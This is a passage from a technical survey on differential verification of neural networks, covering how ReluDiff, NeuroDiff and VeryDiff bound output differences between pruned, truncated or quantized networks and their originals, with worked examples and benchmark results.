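They differ in one weight. For negative x their outputs are equal, and for positive x the difference f(x) − g(x) is 0.1x, so its exact range is [0, 0.1].

We now bound each network separately. ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(−x) between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, g lies between 0 and 2.9. The difference f − g must then lie between 0 − 2.9 and 3 − 0. This interval, [−2.9, 3], is 59 times as wide as the true one.

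Better bounds on the individual networks would not solve this. The exact ranges of f and g are [0, 2] and [0, 1.9], and subtracting them still gives [−1.9, 2], because the subtraction allows f and g to receive different values of x.

Symbolic intervals partly solve this problem by using linear expressions in the inputs, instead of numbers, as lower and upper limits, so 2x minus 1.9x comes out as 0.1x. This works until the first unstable neuron. ReLU(2x) is not linear on [−1, 1], so a simple symbolic verifier replaces it with the interval [0, 2], which does not depend on x.

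Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, showed how much difference this makes with a test that ought to be trivial. They joined two identical copies of a network into a product network and ran two leading single-network verifiers on it to try to prove that the outputs agree. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which is not complete, could not prove it however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second. They also rounded the weights of a toy two-input network to whole numbers and bounded the change in its output. Bounding the two networks separately gave [−25.76, 22.93]. ReluVal's analysis of the product network narrowed this only to [−21.36, 19.13], while ReluDiff's first pass gave [−0.53, 6.81].

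### The update at a linear layer

Let p be the values that enter a layer of f, q the corresponding values in g, and d = p − q their difference. Each network multiplies by its own weights and adds its own biases. Writing p as q + d gives the new difference:

(W_f p + b_f) − (W_g q + b_g) = W_f d + (W_f − W_g) q + (b_f − b_g)

The first term on the right is the old difference times the first network's weights. The second is the change in the weights times the second network's values, and the third is the change in the biases. The equation is exact, so this step adds no error. If the two networks are identical, the last two terms are 0 and d stays 0 in every layer, which is why the test with two copies is so easy for a differential tool.

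In this formula, the full weights multiply any difference from earlier layers, so a small early difference can become a large one. A small change in a weight matters more if the neuron value it multiplies is large. Because q appears on the right side, the verifier must also bound the networks' own values. It does this by analyzing both networks in the ordinary way alongside the difference.

In the example, both networks receive the same x, so d starts at 0. The first hidden neuron's input weight differs by 0.1 between the networks, and the second's is the same. The ReLU inputs therefore differ by 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], at the first neuron and by 0 at the second.

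### Nine cases at a ReLU

A ReLU is harder because the two paired neurons can be in different states. Each is inactive throughout the region, active throughout, or unstable, which makes nine combinations. From here on, p and q stand for the inputs of a single pair of neurons and d for p − q. The table follows the case distinction that Teuber and colleagues use in VeryDiff, the tool from their 2024 paper:

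| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) | New error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | no |
| inactive | active | −q | no |
| active | inactive | p | no |
| active | active | d | no |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(p) | no |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(q) | no |
| unstable | active | d + max(0, −p) | yes |
| active | unstable | d − max(0, −q) | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d | yes |

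The first four cases are exact. The two that combine an inactive neuron with an unstable one reuse the enclosure of ReLU(p) or ReLU(q) that the analysis of the single network has already computed, so they include its error but add none of their own. The last three cases have no linear expression, so the tool adds a term that covers the gap.

The last row holds because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never widens the gap between them. If p is larger than q by 0.1, then ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) is between 0 and 0.1. The last row matters most for similar networks, since two nearly equal neurons tend to be unstable together. The new error depends only on the size of the difference between the neurons. Suppose both neurons range from −10 to 10 but never differ by more than 0.01. Enclosing each ReLU in a zonotope adds an error of up to 2.5 in either direction, so subtracting the two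 enclosures gives an added error of up to 5. Bounding the difference directly adds an error of at most 0.005.

In the example, all four hidden neurons are unstable on [−1, 1]. The first pair contributes a difference in [−0.1, 0.1] and the second contributes 0. The output layer adds these differences with the same weights in both networks, so f − g lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. This interval is about thirty times narrower than the one obtained by bounding each network separately.

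The upper limit is now correct, but the lower limit of −0.1 is still too low. Splitting the region at x = 0 corrects it. On the left half, both neurons of the first pair are inactive and both of the second pair are active, and the difference within each pair is 0. On the right half, the first pair is active and contributes 0.1x, while the second is inactive. Together, the two halves give the exact range, [0, 0.1].

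### Flat bounds and tilted bounds

ReluDiff keeps the difference as a symbolic interval where it can, but at an unstable neuron it usually has to replace expressions with numbers. The printed algorithm also gives a slightly looser bound than the table above when two neurons are unstable and their difference can have either sign. It takes the upper limit from the range of a single neuron, which would give [−0.1, 2] for f − g in the example. Paulsen and colleagues state the tighter limit in a footnote and say they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

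Even so, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test cases, with half an hour allowed for each, while neither of the two single-network tools proved more than 413. The tests compared 49 networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and the recognition of human activities from smartphone sensors with copies whose weights were truncated from 32 bits to 16. On a digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons, where every pixel could vary by three grey levels, ReluDiff proved all 100 cases in a total of 78 seconds and the other tools proved none. With 4,096 hidden neurons, it proved 22 of 100. Truncation changes each weight very little, so these pairs suit the method particularly well.

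Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, improved the treatment of unstable neurons. One can draw ReLU(q + d) − ReLU(q) as a surface above a plane with axes q and d, and this surface consists of four flat pieces. ReluDiff encloses it between two horizontal planes, whose heights are plain numbers. NeuroDiff tilts the planes. If d runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the limits are

upper: u(d − l) / (u − l), lower: −l(d − u) / (u − l)

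For the first pair in the example, l is −0.1, u is 0.1 and d is 0.1x, so the limits are 0.05x + 0.05 and 0.05x − 0.05. The range over the whole region is still [−0.1, 0.1], but at any given x the limits are 0.1 apart instead of 0.2. Both limits still contain x, so the terms in x can cancel if a later layer subtracts a similar expression.

NeuroDiff can also introduce new variables for the differences of some unstable pairs and carry them forward, so that errors can cancel in later layers. Suppose an unstable pair feeds two neurons in the next layer, and the layer after that subtracts one of these neurons from the other. Much of the error from the pair should then cancel, but without the new variable, interval arithmetic counts it twice.

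Paulsen and Wang show the effect of each step on a toy network with two inputs between −2 and 2, again after rounding the weights to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Tilted planes and one new variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Tracking the difference narrows the interval by a factor of about 7.6. The tilted planes narrow it by a further factor of 1.7, and the variable by another factor of 1.2. These factors can compound in a network with more layers. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate on the 49 networks from the earlier paper.

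NeuroDiff does not add a variable for every unstable neuron, because more variables mean larger matrices, and multiplying matrices already takes most of the run time. A variable from a later layer could also refer to variables from earlier ones, and expanding those references on every subregion would take a lot of computation. NeuroDiff therefore replaces the earlier variables with their limits whenever it defines a new one, which loses any cancellation that depended on them. It also caps the total number of variables and favors neurons in the first layers, because their errors have the most layers left to grow through.

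### Differential zonotopes

VeryDiff replaces symbolic intervals with zonotopes. It propagates three zonotopes through the networks in lockstep, one for the values of f, one for the values of g and one for their difference. The zonotope for the difference starts at 0. All three share the variables that describe the input, as the star sets in NNEquiv do, and each approximated ReLU adds an error variable that ranges over [−1, 1].

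The example shows what the third zonotope contributes. Without it, the enclosures of the two outputs are

f: 0.5x + 0.75 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, g: 0.45x + 0.725 + 0.475e₃ + 0.25e₄

where e₁ to e₄ are error variables. Subtracting them leaves 0.05x + 0.025 and all four errors, which nothing can cancel because each belongs to a different neuron. The resulting range is [−1.5, 1.55]. This is better than the [−2.9, 3] from plain intervals because the two zonotopes share x. The differential zonotope is 0.05x + 0.05e₅, with a range of [−0.1, 0.1].

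Zonotopes can give looser bounds than NeuroDiff's planes because the upper and lower limits of a new enclosure differ only in the value of one error variable and so must be parallel. If d runs from −0.1 to 0.3, NeuroDiff's limits after the ReLU stay between −0.1 and 0.3, but VeryDiff's formula allows values down to −0.3. However, no error variable in a zonotope refers to any other, so VeryDiff can keep the old ones when it adds new ones. To check epsilon-equivalence, it computes the bounds as the centre of the final zonotope plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, which doesn't require a linear-programming solver.

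The same construction is useful when the two networks are identical but their inputs differ, as in the 2026 paper *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

### Splitting the region after a failed proof

If the bounds on the difference exceed ε, the networks may differ by more than ε or the bounds may be too loose. ReluDiff first runs both networks on a few sample inputs from the region. If their outputs differ by more than ε on any sample, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, ReluDiff splits the region in two and analyses each half separately, which gives tighter bounds and often leaves fewer unstable neurons.

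Which input to cut can matter a great deal. ReluVal cuts the input with the greatest influence on the output, measured as the width of the input's range times a bound on the gradient. Paulsen and colleagues give a two-input example where this measure is 1.65 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so ReluVal would cut x₁. But the two networks have almost the same weights on x₁ and differ mainly on x₂. ReluDiff instead uses the difference between the two networks' gradients, which gives 0.15 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it cuts x₂.

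On one group of 42 collision-avoidance problems, ReluDiff finished in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours and still left eight unresolved. ReluVal checked over 66 million subregions and ReluDiff about 66,000. On average, it took about 29 successive cuts to produce a subregion in ReluVal and 14 in ReluDiff. Since each cut can double the number of subregions, halving the number of successive cuts saves far more than half the work.

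VeryDiff instead chooses its cuts by estimating how strongly each input influences the outputs. It estimates direct influence from the input's coefficients in the output zonotopes. An input can also have an indirect influence, by making a neuron unstable and so causing an error in later layers. To estimate this, VeryDiff records how strongly each input affects the neuron behind each error variable. It adds the two influences, multiplies the sum by the width of the input's range, and halves the range of the input with the highest score. This score measures influence on the outputs of f and g, not on their difference, so it departs from the reasoning behind ReluDiff's rule. Teuber and colleagues leave a closer study of such rules to future work.

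VeryDiff lacks a completeness guarantee because it cuts only along the input axes. In the example with one input, the cut at x = 0 fell on the crease of every neuron and made them all stable. With two inputs, a crease can run diagonally, like the line x₁ = x₂ in the maximum network. No matter how many times VeryDiff halves a square along its axes, some of the smaller boxes will still lie across the diagonal, and the neuron remains unstable in each of them. NNEquiv cuts along the crease itself, so finitely many cuts make every neuron stable.

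In boxes that lie across a crease, the error shrinks with the box but may never reach 0. Paulsen and colleagues cite an earlier result that finitely many splits can make interval analysis as accurate as one likes, so enough splitting should prove equivalence when the largest true difference is clearly below ε. If the largest difference equals ε, the computed limit may approach ε from above without ever reaching it, and the proof may never finish. Pairs whose largest difference is close to ε are a more common problem, because they need a very large number of boxes.

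The number of inputs is usually a greater obstacle than the missing guarantee. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so halving the range of each once produces 32 boxes. A digit image has 784 pixels, and doing the same would produce about 10^236 boxes. Paulsen and colleagues designed their method for control applications with few inputs and leave open whether this kind of splitting works well elsewhere. VeryDiff drops the variables for pixels that are held fixed, which removes 769 of the 784 when only 15 may vary. If every pixel may vary, most of the proof has to come from the first pass, before any splitting.

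### VeryDiff on pruned networks

For their main comparison, Teuber and colleagues used two sets of pruned networks from earlier research. The first consists of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance and copies with 5 to 30% of their neurons pruned. The ReluDiff paper lists six hidden layers of 50 neurons for each original, while the VeryDiff paper lists five. The input regions are boxes that earlier work had used for safety questions, and ε is 0.05 for outputs between −0.5 and 0.5. This gave 306 questions.

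The second set pairs one digit network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with a copy that lacks 5% of its neurons. The tolerance ε is 1, again about a twentieth of the output range, because scores in ReluDiff's digit networks typically run from −10 to 10. The regions are the balls and sets of free pixels around 100 reference images described earlier, and they gave 701 questions. In both sets, the researchers had already left out every region whose midpoint violates the property.

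They allowed two minutes per question on one thread of a desktop processor. Besides the exact tools NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, they ran two single-network verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on the product network. α,β-CROWN was the fastest verifier in the 2024 VNN-COMP, an annual competition.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
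| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the collision-avoidance questions. On the digit network, it proved twice as many cases as α,β-CROWN but left 287 questions (about 40%) open. MILPEquiv timed out so often that it was run on only the first 400 digit questions, and it proved seven of them. In 13 cases, Marabou reported a counterexample where all the other tools proved equivalence. Teuber and colleagues reported these to Marabou's developers as a possible bug.

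On the digit network, α,β-CROWN and NNEquiv both found more counterexamples than VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN did better because it starts by running attacks, which search directly for a counterexample. A user with both α,β-CROWN and VeryDiff could run these attacks first and start a differential proof only if they find nothing.

On digit questions that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of 517 times faster than α,β-CROWN. According to the paper, this figure may be exaggerated because the settings for α,β-CROWN on these networks reserve 80% of its time for tightening the limits of individual neurons. On the collision-avoidance networks, where this problem does not arise, the median speed-up was 15. The numbers of solved questions are more reliable than the speed-ups, though both apply to a single processor thread.

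Tracking the difference accounts for much more of VeryDiff's lead on the digit network than on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Teuber and colleagues ran a version of the tool that computes only the zonotopes for f and g and subtracts them at the end. On the digit network, it proved 23 cases instead of 352. On ACAS Xu, it proved 149 instead of 150 and was slightly faster in the median case, since it has one fewer zonotope to compute. VeryDiff's lead on ACAS Xu therefore comes almost entirely from other parts of the tool, such as fast zonotope bounds and input splitting. This is likely because a tool can make up for loose bounds by splitting more often when there are only five inputs, but not when hundreds of pixels vary. Consistent with this, the version without difference tracking stopped proving anything at the larger radii.

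VeryDiff had to be compared with NeuroDiff separately because NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted label. On this weaker property, VeryDiff proved 169 collision-avoidance cases to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit cases to NeuroDiff's 410. The digit cases included networks with up to three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. VeryDiff's proportionally smaller lead on digits suggests that NeuroDiff's tilted planes and extra variables already provided most of the benefit on such networks, at least when only one output matters.

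These results bear on whether it is inefficient to run a single-network verifier on a product network. Teuber and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Habeeb and Prabhakar that disputes this view. Teuber and colleagues did not run that paper's tool, and treat α,β-CROWN as a substitute because it also works on product networks. Their own claim covers only pairs with similar weights, and the digit results support it well.

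### Depth, weight changes and the order of neurons

Differential verification needs two networks with the same number of layers, because it pairs each layer of one with a layer of the other. Paired layers can differ in width, since a tool can pad the narrower one with neurons whose weights are all 0. Pruning, truncation and further training all preserve the number of layers. Distillation often changes it, but the exact methods can still compare the resulting networks.

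The pairing must also match neurons that compute similar functions. Writing the two terms of f in the opposite order, as ReLU(−x) + ReLU(2x), doesn't change the function, but a differential tool comparing the two versions pairs 2x with −x and −x with 2x. After the ReLU, the difference can be anything from −1 to 2 within the first pair and from −2 to 1 within the second. The tool can therefore only show that the outputs differ by at most 3, which is no better than separate bounds. Two networks trained from different random starting points have a similar problem, because neuron 17 of one need not resemble neuron 17 of the other.

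Even with the right pairing, the advantage of tracking differences shrinks as the weights move apart. Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that classify rice into two varieties using seven measurements. They pruned between 10 and 90% of the neurons and retrained some of the copies, then compared VeryDiff with and without difference tracking. Where the accumulated weight difference was below 20, tracking made the tool more than 100 times faster in the median case, and sometimes more than 1,000 times. The best results all came from pairs with a weight difference below 100. VeryDiff was checking whether the labels match wherever the first network is confident, so these thresholds may not apply when checking whether the scores stay within ε.

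Difference tracking can still work after a pruned network is retrained. In another test, Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit networks with 200 to 3,072 hidden neurons and trained them further. VeryDiff proved epsilon-equivalence in 484 of 3,200 cases with difference tracking and in 106 without it. The 15% success rate with tracking is well below the 50% on the lightly pruned network. Larger weight changes probably explain part of the drop, but many of these networks are also larger, so the test cannot separate the two causes.

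Difference tracking also helped less with four hidden layers than with two, both in the tests on rice networks and in similar tests on networks for particle physics. This is partly because more layers contain more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues also suspect that over-approximation errors build up from layer to layer, as they do in NNEquiv. If every layer doubles the error it receives, an error from the first layer is about a thousand times larger ten layers later. The researchers advise engineers who plan to verify equivalence to make their networks wider rather than deeper.

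## Proving that two classifiers give the same label

A tight bound on the difference between two networks' outputs does not guarantee that the networks give the same label. To prove top-1 equivalence, a verifier must compare the scores within each network as well as between the networks.

### One linear program for each pair of labels

VeryDiff makes this comparison by linear programming. Once it has pushed a box of inputs through both networks, it has one zonotope for the scores of f, one for the scores of g and one for their difference d. For each pair of different labels k and j, Teuber and colleagues solve the program

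maximise g_j − g_k

subject to f_k ≥ f_l for every other label l, and f = g + d

The unknowns are the zonotopes' variables, each between −1 and 1. The constraint on f limits the search to inputs that f may label k, and the maximum is the most by which g could score j above k on those inputs. If the maximum is 0 or less, g never scores j above k there. If no pair of labels has a positive maximum, the networks are top-1 equivalent on the box.

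A positive maximum may be an error of the approximation. According to Teuber and colleagues, VeryDiff therefore tests the centre of the box and the inputs that maximise the violation in the approximation, and splits the box if none of them gives a real violation.

With n labels there are n(n − 1) programs per box, which is 2 for two labels, 20 for five, 90 for ten and 999,000 for a thousand. All programs for the same k share their constraints, so the solver can start each one from the previous solution. NNEquiv, the 2021 tool by Teuber and colleagues, also needs n(n − 1) programs, but for every linear piece, and one of VeryDiff's boxes can contain many such pieces.

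Take again the functions f(x) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Let them be the scores for label 1, and let both networks give label 2 a fixed score of 1.5. Then f prefers label 1 from x = 0.75 upwards and g only from about x = 0.79, so the labels differ in between, although the scores never differ by more than 0.1. On the whole interval, the two programs have these maxima:

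| Zonotopes used | f ranks label 1 first | f ranks label 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| f and g | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| f, g and their difference | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The 0.10 reflects a real disagreement, but the 0.04 is spurious, because g is never larger than f and so cannot give label 1 where f gives label 2. A cut at x = 0 removes the 0.04.

### Why a bound on the difference rarely settles a label

The difference zonotope reduces the maximum in the table from 1.50 to 0.10, but this still does not prove that the two networks give the same label. The lead of label k over label j is the score for k minus the score for j. Suppose a verifier has shown that g's lead is at most u smaller than f's. Top-1 equivalence concerns all inputs on which f's lead is at least 0, and on those inputs the bound guarantees only that g's lead is at least −u. Any positive u, however small, therefore allows g to score j above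 k on an input where f's lead is at least 0 but less than u.

If both labels occur in the region, the verifier also needs the same argument with k and j exchanged. A plain interval for the change in the lead would then have to exclude both decreases and increases, so it could prove agreement only if the lead were the same in both networks everywhere.

The experiments by Teuber and colleagues agree with this reasoning. They ran VeryDiff with and without difference tracking on top-1 questions about digit networks, again with two minutes per question:

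| Networks | Questions | Proved with tracking | Proved without | Counterexamples with | Counterexamples without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| Pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

When both versions succeeded, tracking made the median run about a quarter longer, because computing the third zonotope takes time that the simpler version can use for further splits.

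Teuber and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds. Their argument applies only if the bounds allow g's lead to be smaller than f's. They call this likely but do not prove that it must happen. The condition fails when g can only increase the leads of f. For example, take the small pruned network from the first section as the reference f and the original network as g. Restoring the deleted neuron adds 3h₁ to the lead of label 1, and h₁ is never negative. Since the pruned version gives label 1 everywhere on the square, this bound alone proves that the labels agree.

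Difference bounds also prove that the two networks give the same label wherever f's lead is larger than u. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this to transfer a robustness proof from a pruned network to the original. The proof transfers if, throughout a ball of inputs, the pruned network's top label leads by more than twice the bound on the difference in scores.

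But when two similar networks both score the same label well above the others, separate bounds on each network may be enough to prove that their labels match. That probably explains why VeryDiff proved so many of the digit cases without tracking, since they all used small regions around single images. Tracking still made the proof 17 times faster in at least one case. The claim of a "fundamental" limitation is therefore convincing for regions that a label boundary crosses, which include most large regions, but it seems too strong for regions well inside one label.

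### Requiring agreement only where the reference is confident

Bounds on the difference between the two networks' outputs become useful again if g only has to match f's label on inputs where f's top class leads by at least some margin t. If that class's lead is at most u smaller in g than in f, it is still at least t − u, so the labels agree whenever u is smaller than t.

Teuber and colleagues take the margin from the confidence that softmax assigns to the top label. For a threshold δ of at least 0.5 and below 1, g is delta-top-1 equivalent to f if

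argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in X where f has confidence of at least δ

The confidence of g does not enter the definition. For label k, the confidence is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j, where z holds the scores of f. A linear program cannot contain exponentials, so the condition needs a linear substitute. Suppose the confidence is at least δ. Multiplying by the sum and collecting the terms for label k on the left gives

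(1 − δ) e^(z_k) ≥ δ × (sum of e^(z_j) over the other labels)

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if we keep only one of them. Dividing and taking logarithms then gives, for each other label j,

z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

This is the margin t. The only change to the linear program is that f_k ≥ f_l becomes f_k ≥ f_l + t.

For δ = 0.9, the margin t is ln 9, or about 2.20. With two labels, the sum has only one term, so the margin condition is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more labels, some less confident inputs also meet the margin condition. Their confidence is lowest when all other labels trail the top one by exactly t. With five labels and δ = 0.9, each of the other four then has a ninth of the top label's weight, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + 4/9) = 9/13, or about 0.69. For n labels, the minimum is δ / (δ + (n − 1)(1 − δ)).

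| δ | Margin | Lowest confidence admitted, 5 labels | Lowest confidence admitted, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

The proof remains sound because it covers every required input, along with some where f's true confidence is below δ. A disagreement on one of these extra inputs can make the proof fail, so VeryDiff checks the actual confidence before it reports a counterexample.

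In the example with two labels, a threshold of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.41. With difference tracking, the two maxima are −0.31 and −0.32, which proves delta-top-1 equivalence without splitting. Without tracking, the maxima are 1.14 and 0.40, so the proof fails. The two networks disagree only where f's confidence is below 0.52.

Some proofs of epsilon-equivalence imply this property. A proof for ε = 1, the tolerance used for the digit networks, shows that one score's lead over another changes by less than 2. If softmax is applied directly to those scores, the two networks agree wherever f is at least 88% confident, because that confidence guarantees a lead of 2.

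### Particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider

Teuber and colleagues tested the new property on their particle-collision classifiers, whose task comes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Custom hardware there selects which events to pass on to ordinary computers. The selection could be based on the type of particle jet, a narrow spray of particles from the collision.

The researchers trained four networks to sort jets into five classes from 16 measurements. Three had two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and one had four layers of 20. They pruned 10 to 50% of the neurons, then trained each pruned network further for either a tenth of a pass or one full pass through the training data. This gave 40 pairs of original and pruned networks. The input regions were boxes that extended 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations on the normalised inputs. For each pair and box, they tried eight thresholds: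 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 0.9999999. Each of the 1,600 questions had a ten-minute time limit.

In 1,427 cases, or 89%, VeryDiff found a real counterexample. Pruning had badly damaged some networks. In the four-layer network, removing 30% or more of the neurons reduced the accuracy from about 75% to about 35%, so no verifier could have proved much about such pairs. The inexact treatment of softmax caused little trouble, since VeryDiff first found a spurious counterexample in only 62 cases and later found a real one in 52 of them.

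VeryDiff proved delta-top-1 equivalence in 77 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. On the cases that both tools proved, of which there were at most 18, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 324. α,β-CROWN does not directly support the output constraint that the property needs, so the researchers had to add a layer to the product network to express it.

α,β-CROWN proved agreement at some threshold for only 10 of the 40 pairs. For seven of those, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold, which covers more inputs. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 0.9999999, which requires f's top logit to exceed every other by about 16. Teuber and colleagues call a guarantee at that threshold extremely limited.

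VeryDiff proved 73 cases without difference tracking, so most of its lead over α,β-CROWN does not come from tracking. Tracking mattered more at moderate thresholds. The seven cases that only the tracking version proved had thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, and the three that only the simpler version proved were all at 0.9999999. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned by 10%, VeryDiff with tracking proved agreement above 90% confidence in 300 seconds. The simpler version timed out after ten minutes, having made four times as many splits and covered 19% of the region. At δ = 0.99, tracking made proofs up to 677 times faster.

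This pattern fits the formula for g's lead. At δ = 0.5 the margin is 0, and the program is the same as for top-1 equivalence. When δ is close to 1, so few inputs remain that separate bounds are often enough. Teuber and colleagues suspect that tracking helps most when δ is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, a range they did not test.

They had more success with the rice networks, where the margin is exact because there are two labels. For networks that they had only pruned, VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 cases with tracking and 200 without it. For networks that they had also retrained, it proved 347 of 1,152 cases with tracking and 339 without it.

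### Confidence thresholds for a single network

The idea of a confidence threshold came from research on single networks. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove robustness for all inputs instead of only around chosen examples. No useful classifier with continuous inputs can be strictly robust everywhere. Two inputs on either side of a label boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so only a network that gives every input the same label would pass.

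Athavale and colleagues require two inputs to get the same label only if the network's confidence at one of them is above κ. For robustness, the inputs may differ by a small tolerance in each feature. For fairness, they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are close in everything else. To check the condition, Athavale and colleagues put two copies of the network into a product network, give each copy its own input and run Marabou on the result.

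They replaced softmax with an approximation made of 35 straight pieces. For n labels, it can underestimate the top label's confidence by up to (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small rounding term. The first term is 0 for two labels, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five, at any threshold. The simpler margin used by Teuber and colleagues has the same worst-case error, but for five labels at a threshold of δ = 0.9 its error is only 0.21, and the error shrinks to 0 as δ approaches 1.

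Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on public data about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. Three were robust wherever their confidence exceeded 50%, and the credit network was robust above 75%. For the defendant network, Marabou found two inputs that differed in ethnicity and received different labels, although the network was 96.9% confident in one of the labels. Marabou could prove fairness only above 99.9% confidence, and the proof took almost three hours. Between these two levels, the softmax approximation is too imprecise to determine whether the network is fair.

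### Inputs that the guarantee leaves out

The obvious objection to delta-top-1 equivalence is that it excludes every input on which the reference network is unsure, and there may be many. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of answers given with 0.8 confidence are correct. The original jet classifiers are right about 75% of the time. If one of them is calibrated, its average confidence is also about 0.75, so its confidence must be below 0.9 on more than a fifth of events. The true share could be much larger.

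The guarantee also depends on the scale of the scores. With two labels, a lead of 4.6 means 99% confidence. Dividing all of f's scores by ten leaves every label the same but lowers this confidence to 61%. A reference network that never reaches δ in the region is trivially equivalent to any other network.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence passes their test trivially. They respond that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, a flaw in its own right that other researchers already work to correct. Teuber and colleagues give a reply specific to equivalence, in which they extend the engineer's existing trust in the reference network to that network's confidence.

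The reply is partly convincing. Poor calibration cannot make a proof of delta-top-1 equivalence false, because the labels agree wherever f's computed confidence reaches δ, whether or not that confidence is justified. Poor calibration only changes which inputs the proof covers. But an engineer may have validated only f's labels, not its confidence, and then a threshold of 0.9 gives little information about how many inputs the proof covers or how important they are.

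A verifier can at least detect an empty guarantee by searching for an input that reaches the confidence threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports this check for networks built from logic gates instead of ReLUs. The study searched for the lowest threshold at which each network is robust, then checked whether any valid input reaches it. On one income dataset, no valid input reached the threshold at the two largest tolerances.

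The guarantee depends on f's confidence. Once g has replaced f, the deployed system no longer computes that confidence, so it cannot check whether the guarantee covers the current input. Proving the property with f and g swapped would solve this, since g's label would then match f's wherever g is confident. This needs a separate proof because the definition is not symmetric.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* applies VeryDiff's method to the robustness property of Athavale and colleagues. It also proposes a weaker, symmetric version of the property, because the original can fail even for networks that seem secure. The new version requires matching labels only if the network is confident at both inputs. The tool handles networks with up to 561 inputs and either 500 ReLU neurons in one layer or 50 in each of six layers. The paper gives the earlier limit as 15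 ReLU neurons, although Athavale and colleagues describe networks of up to 50.

The symmetric condition would be much weaker than requiring the two networks to give the same label. It would accept a pair in which f gives label 1 with 99% confidence and g gives label 2 with 55%. That is tolerable if the deployed system passes g's low-confidence answers to a person or a slower program, but not if it acts on every label.

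## Quantized networks and rounding on real hardware

The proofs described so far treat both networks as functions on the real numbers, so rounding can invalidate them. A quantized network rounds to a small set of numbers, and even an unquantized network rounds after nearly every step on ordinary hardware.

### One weight in four bits

The most common scheme replaces a real number w with a whole number:

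q = clamp(round(2^F × w))

The integer q then represents q / 2^F, where F is the number of bits after the binary point. The "clamp" operation replaces any value outside the available range with the nearest limit. Four bits, including a sign bit, allow whole numbers from −8 to 7. With F = 2, a weight of 1.2 becomes 4.8, which rounds to 5, so the network computes with 5/4 = 1.25. A weight of 3 becomes 12, which is out of range, so the network stores 7 and computes with 7/4 = 1.75.

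If an engineer quantizes only the weights, the result is another ReLU network with slightly different weights, and the tools for pruned networks still apply. ReluDiff's tests with 16-bit weights were of this kind. To save computation as well as memory, engineers also quantize the values that pass between layers. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, illustrate the effect with a small network:

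h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂), y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The four-bit version rounds every weight, as well as h₁ and h₂, to a multiple of 0.25. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, which the original divides by 15 and the four-bit version divides by 16. At (9, 6), the original computes h₁ = 0.64 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.192. The four-bit version computes h₁ = 0.609, rounds it to 0.5 and outputs 0.125.

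As x₁ grows, the quantized h₁ rises in steps, for example from 0.5 directly to 0.75. The usual tools assume that the output has no jumps and that an active neuron passes its input on unchanged, and neither holds here. On the nine inputs within one unit of (9, 6), the two outputs differ by up to 0.067. If only the weights were quantized, the largest difference would be 0.044, so a tool that ignored the rounding of h₁ and h₂ would report a bound that is too small.

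### Bounding the quantization error with QEBVerif

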